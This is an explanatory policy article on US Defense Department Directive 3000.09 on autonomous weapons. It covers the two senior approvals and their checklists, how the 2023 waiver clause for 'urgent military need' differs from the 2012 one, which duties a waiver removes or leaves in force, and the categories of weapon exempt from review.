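# Waiving senior review of US autonomous weapons for urgent military need

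## What the senior review checks and who conducts it

US policy on autonomous weapons lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, waive the policy's senior review "in cases of urgent military need". A weapon that selects its own targets could then enter development, or reach troops in combat, without the approval it would otherwise need from top officials.

The policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter issued it as Deputy Secretary in November 2012, and a later Deputy Secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved a reissue on January 25, 2023. That reissue, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the source of every definition, official and checklist below; in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. (The department has also gone by the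 secondary name Department of War since an executive order of September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes, so newer documents use the title Secretary of War.)

The directive's stated aim is to make failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement" less likely and less harmful. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

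The directive requires extra approvals for certain weapons. It does not ban autonomous weapons, although news reports have often claimed that it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), written by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, corrects that claim and adds that the United States was not known to have fully autonomous lethal weapons in its inventory. Which weapons need the extra approvals depends first on the directive's definitions.

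### Semi-autonomous, autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

The definitions rest on what the operator decides. How sophisticated the machine is does not matter.

A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. With a fire-and-forget missile, for example, a person picks the target and the missile steers itself there. The weapon may itself search for and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen and time the shot, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

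An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without an operator intervening further. For example, a loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. It is autonomous if its operator launches it to strike any tank of a certain model that it comes across, but semi-autonomous if the operator sends it only against a particular formation of enemy tanks that the operator has chosen.

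The difference depends on the phrase "specific target group", which the 2023 reissue defines for the first time. The phrase covers a particular formation of tanks but not a particular model of tank. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, calls this the most significant clarification in the reissue (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023). He is now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

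An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but its design lets operators stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Scharre's example is Aegis, the combat system that defends US Navy ships against aircraft and missiles and has modes with varying levels of autonomy. The directive's glossary defines a supervised weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon, so human supervision does not by itself exempt a weapon from the senior review, though the directive exempts some uses of supervised weapons, most of them defensive. Everyday discussion often treats supervised weapons ("human on the loop") as separate from autonomous ones ("human out of the loop"), and the Congressional Research Service also lists them as separate categories.

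These definitions may change. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors a more modest update. The 2023 text excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so the CSIS proposal would greatly affect the review.

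### The two approvals

An autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories needs approval twice, and three officials have to agree each time.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both stages | Under Secretary of Defense for Policy; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary of Defense for Policy; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| This stage only | Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering | Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment |

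The Vice Chairman is the country's second-ranking military officer, and the under secretaries are civilians. The third reviewer differs between the two stages because of a reorganization. Under the 2012 text, Scharre explains, a single under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics took part in both approvals. The department split that job in two in 2018, and the 2023 text assigned each new under secretary to the stage closest to that office's work.

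For major defense acquisition programs, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision that moves a program from maturing its technology to engineering a product. For other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review, which comes at the end of the technology maturation phase. Laboratory work and early prototypes therefore come before the first approval.

Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to testing, exercises or experiments. The acquisition route makes no difference. Giving a commander a few prototypes for use in combat is fielding, even if the program office still calls the effort a demonstration.

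The organization that wants the weapon starts the process by sending a request to the Under Secretary for Policy, marked for the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. The organization may be a military department, Special Operations Command or a defense agency. A refusal at either stage ends the process on the directive's flowchart, with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system." The review provisions set no deadline for the officials to answer.

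### What the officials verify

Each approval has its own list of seven items. The table pairs the items by subject and keeps the Department of Defense's numbering.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgment | 1. The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, given how planners expect to use the weapon. | 1. Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow that judgment, along with careful and lawful use. 4. Operators and commanders have training and doctrine that explain what the autonomy can and cannot do, and they use them. 5. Trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off. |
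| Limits of time and place | 2. The design keeps each engagement within the time and area that commanders and operators intend; failing that, the weapon breaks off or asks the operator. | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | 3. The design and the concept for using the weapon together account for risks to people and things that are not targets. | No separate item |
| Failure and interference | 4. The design, including safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity, makes failures less likely and less harmful. | 2. Those protections are in place, and so is a monitoring regime to catch changes in environment, data or use that could cause failures. |
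| Testing | 5. Plans exist to establish that the weapon is reliable, effective and suitable under realistic conditions, including enemy action. | 3. Tests have assessed the weapon under such conditions and have shown that programmers can correct unintended behavior quickly. |
| Artificial intelligence, if the weapon uses it | 6. Plans exist to meet the department's AI ethics principles and responsible-AI strategy. | 6. Deployment and use of the AI will be consistent with both. |
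| Law | 7. Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review. | 7. Lawyers have completed a legal review. |

The first list is mostly about designs and plans, while the second mostly asks for evidence. For the tank-hunting munition, officials at the first stage would want to know how long it can circle and over how much ground, what it does when the time runs out, and what keeps it from attacking a tractor. At the second stage they would want test results, including how the munition performed against jamming and decoys, and evidence that the soldiers who will launch it understand when it is likely to be wrong.

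#### Human judgment

The first item on each list repeats the directive's central requirement, that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not use the phrase "meaningful human control", which is common in the international debate. Britain's Ministry of Defence has adopted its own form of that phrase, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the directive requires a "human in the loop", a point that CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made about the 2012 version.

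The Congressional Research Service explains that judgment means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander can exercise this judgment before launch and have no part in the individual strike. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. That flexibility is reasonable, since a system that shoots down rockets and one that hunts vehicles near a town hardly call for the same arrangement, but it leaves the three officials to decide the right level for each weapon.

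Pentagon officials sometimes promise more human control than the directive requires. In June 2026 an official told Bloomberg News that the department keeps a human "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" (carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). Someone preparing or auditing a review file under the 2023 text has to use the directive's looser standard.

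#### Risk to non-targets

The item on non-targets was added in 2023. Scharre considers it an important addition because much of the worry about autonomous weapons is that they will attack something other than the intended target. The item appears only on the first list, so officials deciding on fielding consider the subject only indirectly, through the legal review and through testing, which has to match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. If a weapon missed the first approval and went through only the second, officials would never assess its risk to non-targets directly.

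The limits on time and place also appear only on the first list, but this gap matters less because the directive's general policy imposes those limits on all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they need senior review. Scharre reads the policy as ruling out weapons with no bounds in time and geography.

#### Testing and failure

Neither list contains a numerical threshold, such as a maximum rate of wrong engagements. Testing has to meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement or of outside interference, so a weapon that could do more harm needs stronger evidence. The glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. The definition expressly does not require achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing. The Under Secretary for Research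 and Engineering is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which Scharre expects to help determine how safe a weapon must be.

He also points out that the directive's wording has softened. The 2012 version called for measures that would "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated, while the 2023 version calls for measures that "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. The newer wording is arguably more accurate about what testing can achieve, and it also gives the reviewing officials more to decide.

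The military departments test the weapons. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees the Pentagon's trials under realistic combat conditions, judges whether the weapons under that office's oversight have met the standard. The three officials verify that this work was done and that it supports the decision they are being asked to make.

#### Law and artificial intelligence

The sponsoring organization must arrange a legal review of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it intends to acquire or modify. The review must cover all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. For weapons in the senior review, the organization coordinates the legal review with the Pentagon's General Counsel. The lawyers report twice because the design they examine before development may change by the time the weapon is built.

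The AI items apply only to autonomous weapons that use AI, which not all do. These items apply five principles that the department adopted in 2020, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last principle is the most concrete for a weapon, because it means people must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behavior.

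### The working group

The 2023 text created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to support the three senior officials, who cannot work through test reports and software documentation on their own. The Under Secretary for Policy names the group's chair and approves its charter. Its members represent the three under secretaries, the General Counsel, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and four parts of the Joint Staff: strategy, communications and cyber, force structure, and the Chairman's legal counsel. All members must be federal employees or active-duty service members, which excludes contractors.

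On request, the group also advises organizations, before they file anything, on whether a weapon needs senior approval and what problems are likely to come up in a review. According to Scharre, the 2012 directive described a review process without making clear how to start it or whom to ask. Breaking Defense, a defense news outlet, described the new group as a "central clearinghouse".

The working group can tell a program office that its weapon needs review and can point out a weak test plan, but only the three officials can approve or refuse the weapon.

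### The legal rank of a directive

DoD Directive 3000.09 is internal policy rather than a statute, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. It binds the military departments, the combatant commands, the defense agencies and the rest of the department, and sets out what they must do before they develop or field certain weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* attributes the 2023 reissue partly to internal rules that directives be reissued within certain periods, and partly to changes in the world and in the department.

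The Congressional Research Service reports that section 251 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. The requirement does not give the committees power to block a change.

Some of the requirements that officials verify come from the law of war and treaties, which outrank Directive 3000.09 and would bind the department even without it. The two senior approvals exist only because the directive requires them. A Deputy Secretary created them in 2012, another kept them in 2023, and both versions of the directive let the Deputy Secretary waive them.

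## What the waiver removes and what stays in force

A waiver under the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 removes the two senior approvals and the checks that the three officials make at each stage. The organization that wants the weapon must still design it to allow human judgment, test it and have lawyers review it, but it no longer has to convince the three officials that it has done so.

### Whether a newer version exists

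As of early December 2026, the 2023 directive appears to be the latest public version. NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on December 2, describes the Pentagon's latest orders on drones and robotics but does not mention an updated directive.

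A news story's omission is weak evidence, and the department could have issued an update without publishing it. The department cleared both earlier versions for public release, but the White House memorandum called for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so some of the newer rules on military AI may stay secret. The office of the Under Secretary for Policy issues guidance on the directive, so anyone preparing a waiver request should ask that office which version applies.

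The memorandum does not mention the waiver clause. It requires the updated directive to respect "the chain of command and operational authorities" and to fit the administration's wider AI policy, whose aims include removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and testing rigorously. Someone drafting a new clause could cite the aim of rapid deployment to loosen the waiver, or the aim of rigorous testing to tighten it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads the memorandum as placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The memorandum also orders an annual review of the directive, so the wording could change often, and a waiver file should give the date of the text it relies on.

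Congress may change the rules as well. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defense bill would instruct the Pentagon to update the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, while the Senate committee's version has its own rules on autonomous weapons. The association says the path to final passage is uncertain. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a separate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, that would write requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law. If Congress made the review a legal requirement, the Deputy Secretary could waive it only as far as the law allowed.

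### How the clause changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's 2012 clause remained in place for just over ten years. A May 2017 amendment to the directive only updated titles and references. The 2023 reissue changed almost every part of the clause but left the decision with the same official.

| | 2012 text (Enclosure 3, paragraph 2) | 2023 text (paragraph 4.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
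| Who may ask | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics; "and" the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; "or" the Vice Chairman |
| Who decides | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| When | "urgent military operational need" | "urgent military need" |
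| What the waiver can cover | The requirements in section 1 of Enclosure 3 | The requirements in Section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c |
| What it cannot cover | The requirement for a legal review | No exception stated |

The department does not appear to have explained any of these changes publicly, so their purpose has to be inferred from the text.

#### From "and" to "or"

The 2012 clause is most naturally read as requiring a joint request. It named the same three officials who had to agree before a weapon could go ahead, and it joined them with "and", as the approval requirement did. A lawyer could argue that the clause listed three people who could each ask alone. The 2023 wording removed this ambiguity by allowing any one of four officials to make the request.

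If all three reviewers had to request the waiver together, all three already wanted the weapon to go ahead, and the waiver only let them proceed before completing the checks. Under the 2023 clause, one reviewer can request a waiver over another's objection. Suppose the Vice Chairman wants the tank-hunting munition for a war that has just begun, and the Under Secretary for Policy refuses because the munition has never faced decoys in a test. The Vice Chairman can ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver without the under secretary's consent. The clause does not rule out a request that follows a refusal, and it does not require the requester to inform the other reviewers. It also does not require the Deputy Secretary to consult them, though a sensible one would surely do so.

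The clause also lets officials request a waiver of a review stage in which they have no vote. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, for example, does not vote on fielding but can ask for a waiver of the fielding approval.

To get a waiver, a military department or combatant commander must persuade one of the four officials to ask for it. Combatant commanders are the senior officers who run US operations in a region or a field such as special operations. The directive has them pass their operational needs through the Chairman, so the Vice Chairman is probably their most natural sponsor.

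#### The missing word "operational"

Neither version defines the need that justifies a waiver. The word "operational", later dropped, suggested a need arising from military operations, such as troops under attack from a new kind of drone. Without it, an official could more easily argue that a rival's growing arsenal creates an urgent military need in peacetime.

The waiver can cover the approval before formal development, when a weapon may be years away from any operation, so "operational" may simply have been dropped because it never suited that stage very well. Dropping it clearly makes the clause broader as written, but it is hard to say whether anyone intended that.

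#### The reach of the waiver

The 2012 waiver clause covered requirements in an enclosure to the directive but did not mention paragraph 4.d of the main text, which also required the senior approvals. On a literal reading, the Deputy Secretary could waive the requirement in the enclosure but not the same requirement in 4.d. The 2023 clause fixes this by naming paragraph 1.2.c, which replaced 4.d.

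#### Telling the two versions apart

Copies of the 2012 text are still in circulation, and its waiver clause is easily mistaken for the one in the newer directive. The phrase "urgent military operational need" and the protection of the legal review within the waiver itself appear only in the 2012 version, while the Vice Chairman is named only in the 2023 version.

A summary can also match neither the 2012 directive nor the 2023 text. The Congressional Research Service (2022) listed the reviewers as the Under Secretary for Policy, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and either of the two under secretaries who had divided up the old acquisition job. The Chairman is a reviewer only in the 2012 directive, which does not mention the two newer under secretaries. The summary also applied the review to certain semi-autonomous weapons, which the 2023 text exempts unless they have an autonomous mode.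 The description was reasonable at the time because the Pentagon had reorganized without rewriting the directive, but a staff officer who followed it now could seek approval from the wrong military officer. The Congressional Research Service updated the primer in March 2026, so the date on a copy matters.

### Which duties the waiver covers

The 2023 clause lets the Deputy Secretary waive Section 4, which contains the review procedure and both checklists, and paragraph 1.2.c, which requires the approvals. The rest of the Department of Defense's 2023 text remains in force. The table assumes that the Deputy Secretary waives everything the clause allows.

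| Duty | Place in the 2023 text | Effect of a full waiver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Get three officials' approval before formal development | 1.2.c, 4.1 | Waived |
| Get three officials' approval before fielding | 1.2.c, 4.1 | Waived |
| Have those officials verify both checklists | 4.1.c, 4.1.d | Waived |
| Show that design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | 4.1.c(3) | Waived, with no direct equivalent elsewhere |
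| Complete legal reviews as a condition of senior approval | 4.1.c(7), 4.1.d(7) | Waived |
| Arrange a legal review of the intended acquisition | 2.9.c | Still binding |
| Design the weapon for appropriate human judgment | 1.2.a, 2.9.a | Still binding |
| Keep engagements within the intended time and area | 1.2.a(1) | Still binding |
| Build in safety features, tamper protection and cybersecurity | 1.2.a(2), 2.9.b | Still binding |
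| Give operators controls that they can readily understand | 1.2.a(3), 2.9.b | Still binding |
| Test and verify hardware and software | 1.2.a(1), 2.9.b, Section 3 | Still binding |
| Train operators and certify their training | 2.9.b | Still binding |
| Monitor for changes that call for more testing | 2.9.b, Section 3 | Still binding |
| Follow the AI ethics principles, if the weapon uses AI | 1.2.f | Still binding |
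| Use the weapon with care and within the law of war | 1.2.b, 2.12.b | Still binding |
| Submit the weapon for senior review | 2.9.e | Probably lapses with the approvals |
| Refrain from using the weapon without "specific approval" | 2.12.c | Still binding if read literally |

Most of the checklist items correspond to a duty that the waiver leaves in force, but the item on risks to non-targets does not. The closest remaining duty is to minimize failures, which still requires developers to make it unlikely that the tank-hunting munition attacks a tractor. Under the waiver, they no longer have to show anyone, before development, how the munition's targeting logic and the plan for using it work together to protect the tractor.

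The waiver also leaves a smaller gap in the rules on correcting faults. Before fielding, the officials normally verify that programmers can change the weapon's software fast enough to correct unintended behavior. Section 3 keeps a similar test for weapons that use AI, but the waiver removes the requirement to demonstrate rapid reprogramming for autonomous weapons that run on conventional software.

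The clause does not mention partial waivers, but a Deputy Secretary who can waive all of the requirements can presumably waive only some of them. For example, a waiver could skip the approval before development and keep the one before fielding. That would keep the check on test results but remove the only direct check on non-targets, so a careful Deputy Secretary would move that check to the approval before fielding.

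### The legal review

Despite the missing exception, the 2023 directive still requires a legal review before the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon. Paragraph 2.9.c separately requires the acquiring organization to arrange one. The waiver does not cover that paragraph, which rests partly on two other Pentagon directives, on acquisition and on the law of war, that the waiver does not affect. The Deputy Secretary also cannot waive the law of war itself.

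But the 2023 waiver weakens the legal review in ways that the 2012 waiver did not. The 2012 waiver kept the legal reviews on the checklists, and the acquiring organization had to complete those reviews in coordination with the Pentagon's General Counsel. Under the 2023 text, the General Counsel's duty to coordinate on a particular weapon applies to weapons "submitted in accordance with Paragraph 1.2.c". If a weapon is not submitted because of a waiver, that duty does not clearly apply. The General Counsel still provides guidance on significant legal issues in autonomy and could ask to see the file, but the acquiring organization's lawyers might end up doing the review alone.

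A full waiver can also delay legal review, because it removes the preliminary review, which takes place while the design is still fairly cheap to change. Paragraph 2.9.c requires a review of the "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" of a weapon but does not set a separate early stage. After a waiver, the lawyers might first see the munition once its sensors and targeting software are settled. If they found that it could not distinguish a tank from a civilian vehicle in the intended setting, the options would be to restrict its use, redesign it under time pressure or abandon it.

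It is unclear why the drafters dropped the exception. They may have thought it redundant because the services have a separate duty to conduct legal reviews, but the services already had that duty in 2012, when the earlier drafters included the exception. The 2023 drafters may instead have wanted to let the Deputy Secretary dispense with the General Counsel's involvement in an emergency. The text gives little reason to think that they wanted to dispense with legal review altogether, since they added paragraph 1.2.c to the list of provisions the Deputy Secretary can waive but did not add 2.9.c.

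A legal review can also become much faster without any waiver. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone systems on September 28, 2026, under which lawyers should finish reviewing such weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also stops the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. (Hegseth later reissued his counter-drone guidance in a corrected version, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported in November, so anyone relying on the exact terms should check them there.)

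The memo covers only counter-drone systems, many of which shoot at machines and pose fewer legal problems than a weapon that hunts vehicles. If the department applied the same deadline to the tank-hunting munition, the lawyers would depend heavily on the test reports they received. Ten days is enough time to read a report on how the munition performs around civilian traffic, but probably not to commission new tests.

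### Surviving duties without a senior check

The requirements that still apply after a waiver are strict as written. Section 3 requires "rigorous" verification and "realistic" testing, whatever the acquisition route, and testers must look for unexpected behavior and account for an enemy who adapts. But there is no numerical pass mark, so someone has to decide when the results are good enough.

In a normal review, three officials who neither built the weapon nor command the troops waiting for it must accept the evidence. After a waiver, that judgment falls mainly to the organization that asked for the weapon, and nobody without a stake in the answer has to agree. Even acting in good faith, a program manager who knows that soldiers are dying for lack of a weapon will naturally find a short test series more convincing than an outsider would. The manager may be right, because delay can also lead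 to deaths.

The waiver also removes the second checklist's requirement that officials verify test results before fielding. The rest of the directive requires testing but doesn't say it must be complete before troops receive the weapon, though other acquisition rules may set that deadline for a given program. Under Directive 3000.09 alone, a service with a waiver could argue that it was meeting its testing duty while the munition was already in combat and some trials were still scheduled. Section 3 gives some support to the opposite view because it describes testing as the way to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, which makes little sense if the testing comes after use. A waiver memo could settle the question by listing the tests that must be complete before the first operational use.

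#### Who still looks at the tests

Some outside scrutiny remains. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must still oversee and evaluate developmental testing, the trials engineers run while building a weapon. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer still monitors the AI in these weapons and advises the Secretary. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation's role is also unchanged, but it covers only weapons under that office's oversight. The office approves test plans for major programs and others the department has designated, so a small batch of munitions bought urgently could easily fall outside its oversight.

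None of these officials can stop the weapon under the provisions that stay in force. If the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering concluded that the developmental tests were poor, the directive would not require anyone to act on that conclusion before the weapon is fielded. The working group still exists, but no one has to consult it before the Deputy Secretary decides.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that the Pentagon needed to update its testing policies to better support modernization. The department considered modernizing its testing crucial to getting weapons to troops faster.

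#### What happens to guidance that nobody enforces

A GAO review published in October 2026 offers some evidence on how Pentagon programs treat safety guidance that does not come with an approval requirement. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarizes the review, which covered 10 military AI projects chosen from more than 300. The guidance was a set of six tenets for responsible AI that the Pentagon had issued in a 2021 memo. Most of the officials surveyed had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four of the 10 reported that their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations.

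The review covered only ten projects, which included surveillance and decision-making tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also noted that the tenets came in a memo and were not a formal instruction. The duties in Directive 3000.09 are binding, so programs have a stronger reason to follow them. Still, the findings on monitoring are worrying for a waived weapon. The directive requires monitoring, but after a waiver no senior official has to verify that a monitoring plan exists. A system could therefore reach the field when program staff do not know who will monitor it, and no one would be required to check.

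Expert help is also scarce. The Pentagon division that helps educate programs about responsible AI had authority to hire 10 people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. GAO reported that the department was unlikely to fill the rest. A service rushing to field a weapon would compete with hundreds of other projects for those three people's time.

#### A command that the directive does not name

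A planned reorganization also complicates who is responsible for the duties that a waiver leaves in force. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. According to Vincent, the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027, with some of the powers of a military service. The officials setting it up planned to consult Congress on acquisition powers by the end of December 2026. If Congress did not pass the necessary legislation, they wrote, the Secretary could "delegate available authorities as necessary".

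The 2023 text requires the heads of the military departments, Special Operations Command, the defense agencies and the department's field activities to arrange legal reviews. The new command would fit none of these categories. The directive's general policy and testing rules would still apply to its weapons, because the directive covers all combatant commands. But if the command bought an autonomous weapon itself, paragraph 2.9.c would not clearly make its commander responsible for the legal review. If a military service bought the weapon for the command, that service would remain responsible for the review.

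The gap would matter most under a waiver, because 2.9.c would then be the directive's main remaining guarantee that lawyers examine the weapon. Adding the new command to the directive's list could close the gap. Until then, a waiver for one of the command's weapons should name the person who must arrange the legal review.

### Provisions that still refer to approval

Two paragraphs outside the waiver's scope still depend on the senior approvals. One of them, paragraph 2.9.e, requires the services to submit autonomous weapons to the senior officials before development and again before fielding, but it covers only weapons "for which approval is required". So once the Deputy Secretary has waived the approvals, the services most likely no longer have to submit the weapon.

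Paragraph 2.12.c is harder to reconcile with the waiver. It requires combatant commanders to ensure that nobody uses an autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories "without specific approval in accordance with Paragraph 1.2.c". A weapon whose review was waived has no such approval. Under a literal reading, the Deputy Secretary could allow the Army to field the munition, but the commander in the theater would still be forbidden to fire it.

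That result would defeat the purpose of the waiver, so it is more sensible to read a waiver of paragraph 1.2.c as also satisfying any rule that relies on it. A commander's lawyer could still hesitate, because the drafters named two sets of provisions in the waiver clause and left out 2.12.c, which has the separate purpose of stopping commanders from modifying a weapon or putting it to a new use without review. The difficulty predates the reissue, since the 2012 text had a similar provision for commanders. The 2012 submission duty had the same problem because it applied to every weapon outside the exempt categories, whether or not approval was still required. The reissue fixed the submission duty but not the provision for commanders.

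The simplest remedy is for the waiver memo to mention 2.12.c and state that the waiver counts as specific approval for a described use. Clause 4.2 does not expressly give the Deputy Secretary power over that paragraph, but a Deputy Secretary issued the directive and could presumably make an exception to it. The memo's description of the use sets the limits of the approval. If the memo allows strikes on armored vehicles in open desert, a commander who wants to use the same munition near a town has to request another approval. If it waives the requirements for "the system", the commander can argue that the waiver also covers use near the town.

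A similar question is whether the waiver covers later versions of the weapon. Under the normal rules, a modified version of an approved weapon can rely on the earlier approval unless the changes are substantial. A waived weapon has no earlier approval to rely on, and paragraph 1.2.c requires a review for any autonomous weapon that officials have not previously reviewed and approved, unless it is exempt. A software update that allowed the munition to attack trucks as well as tanks should therefore go to the senior officials, unless the waiver also covers updated versions. The clause does not address this, and the answer could determine whether senior officials ever review a weapon whose software changes every few weeks in wartime.

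### What the clause leaves out

The waiver clause is a single sentence. It contains no definition of urgency, no conditions, no time limit, no duty to report and no requirement to review the weapon later. It also does not require the Deputy Secretary to give reasons or the requester to show what evidence already exists.

NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policy, but it lets agency heads make exceptions. The rules for those exceptions are much tighter and far more detailed than the rules for waiving the review of an autonomous weapon.

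| | Waiver of senior review (2023 text) | Contract exceptions (NSPM-11) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justification | "urgent military need", undefined | The relationship is necessary for national security; examples include operational imperatives and testing |
| Conditions | None stated | Appropriate risk mitigation and enhanced oversight |
| Longest duration | None stated | One year |
| Reporting | None in the directive | The agency head personally reports in writing to two of the President's assistants within 30 days |

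An agency that wants to keep using a company's software under one of these exceptions has to review the exception within a year, but a service that obtains a waiver for the tank-hunting munition does not have to review the waiver. The comparison is imperfect, because a commander could lose a weapon in the middle of a battle if a waiver expired automatically, while the end of a software contract is usually easier to plan for. That risk is a reason to allow renewals, but hardly a reason to omit an expiration date.

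Hegseth's counter-drone memo is also meant to save time. When tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals so that troops can use a system while the longer paperwork continues, ExecutiveGov reports. Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation. Clause 4.2 doesn't require evidence from testing or a provisional approval.

Directive 3000.09 has a documentation rule for weapons that are exempt from senior review, but no matching rule for weapons that need the review and have it waived. If a service decides that its weapon is exempt, Pentagon acquisition guidance must require it to document that decision, and the directive recommends doing so both before development and before fielding. A waiver will almost certainly produce some paperwork, since an official has to request it and the Deputy Secretary has to respond, but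 the directive does not specify what the paperwork must contain or who must keep it. Congress has taken up the waiver separately in defense legislation, as the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) notes in a commentary on the legislation's AI provisions.

The missing time limit probably has the largest practical effect. Unless the Deputy Secretary writes an end date into the waiver, the directive does not require anyone to reconsider it when the urgent need ends. That may happen within months, but munitions can be stored for years, so a weapon that skipped the senior review could still be available in a later war.

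## Deciding whether a weapon needs a waiver at all

A weapon needs a waiver only if it would otherwise need senior review, and many weapons that choose their own targets do not need that review. Paragraph 1.2.d of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) exempts four categories of weapon. Before drafting a request to the Deputy Secretary, officials should check whether the weapon is exempt, then whether an earlier approval covers it, and then whether its use is a genuine experiment.

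The directive also does not apply at all to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers manually (with a laser or a wire, for example) or mines. The exclusion of mines could cause trouble because the directive's glossary does not define a mine, and a munition that lands beside a road and waits for a tank to drive past behaves much like one. An office that classified such a munition as a mine would avoid the directive's testing rules as well as the review, though it would have to satisfy the separate rules on mines.

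### The questions, in order

#### Is the weapon semi-autonomous?

A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review if it has no mode intended for autonomous operation. A weapon with one such mode needs the review, even if commanders expect to use that mode only once a year. Officials therefore have to check every setting, including what the weapon does when its radio link fails.

The word "intended" leaves some room for argument. If a manufacturer ships a munition with target-picking software installed but locked, the program office could fairly claim that the locked feature is not an intended mode. Unlocking it later would be a modification and would reopen the question of whether the weapon needs a waiver.

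Homing missiles are harder to classify. Some lock on to a target only after launch, when the seeker (the sensor that guides them) switches on. Under the directive, they are semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only targets the operator selected. The classification therefore depends partly on how the crew uses the missile. If the crew fires at a column of tanks that it spotted a minute ago, the missile is semi-autonomous, but if the crew fires the same missile over a ridge at whatever armor may be there, it is hard to say that an operator selected the target. The directive doesn't set a minimum probability.

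#### Is it a supervised defense against equipment?

Supervised weapons are exempt when they defend certain things and target "materiel", the military's word for equipment as opposed to people. The other conditions depend on what the weapon protects.

| What the weapon defends | Attack it has to be meeting | Other conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An installation with people | Time-critical (too fast for slow decisions) or saturation (too many threats at once) | Static, local defense; the weapon may be elsewhere on a network |
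| A vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard | Time-critical or saturation | Local defense, from on board or over a network |
| A deployed uncrewed vehicle or vessel | None stated | None stated |

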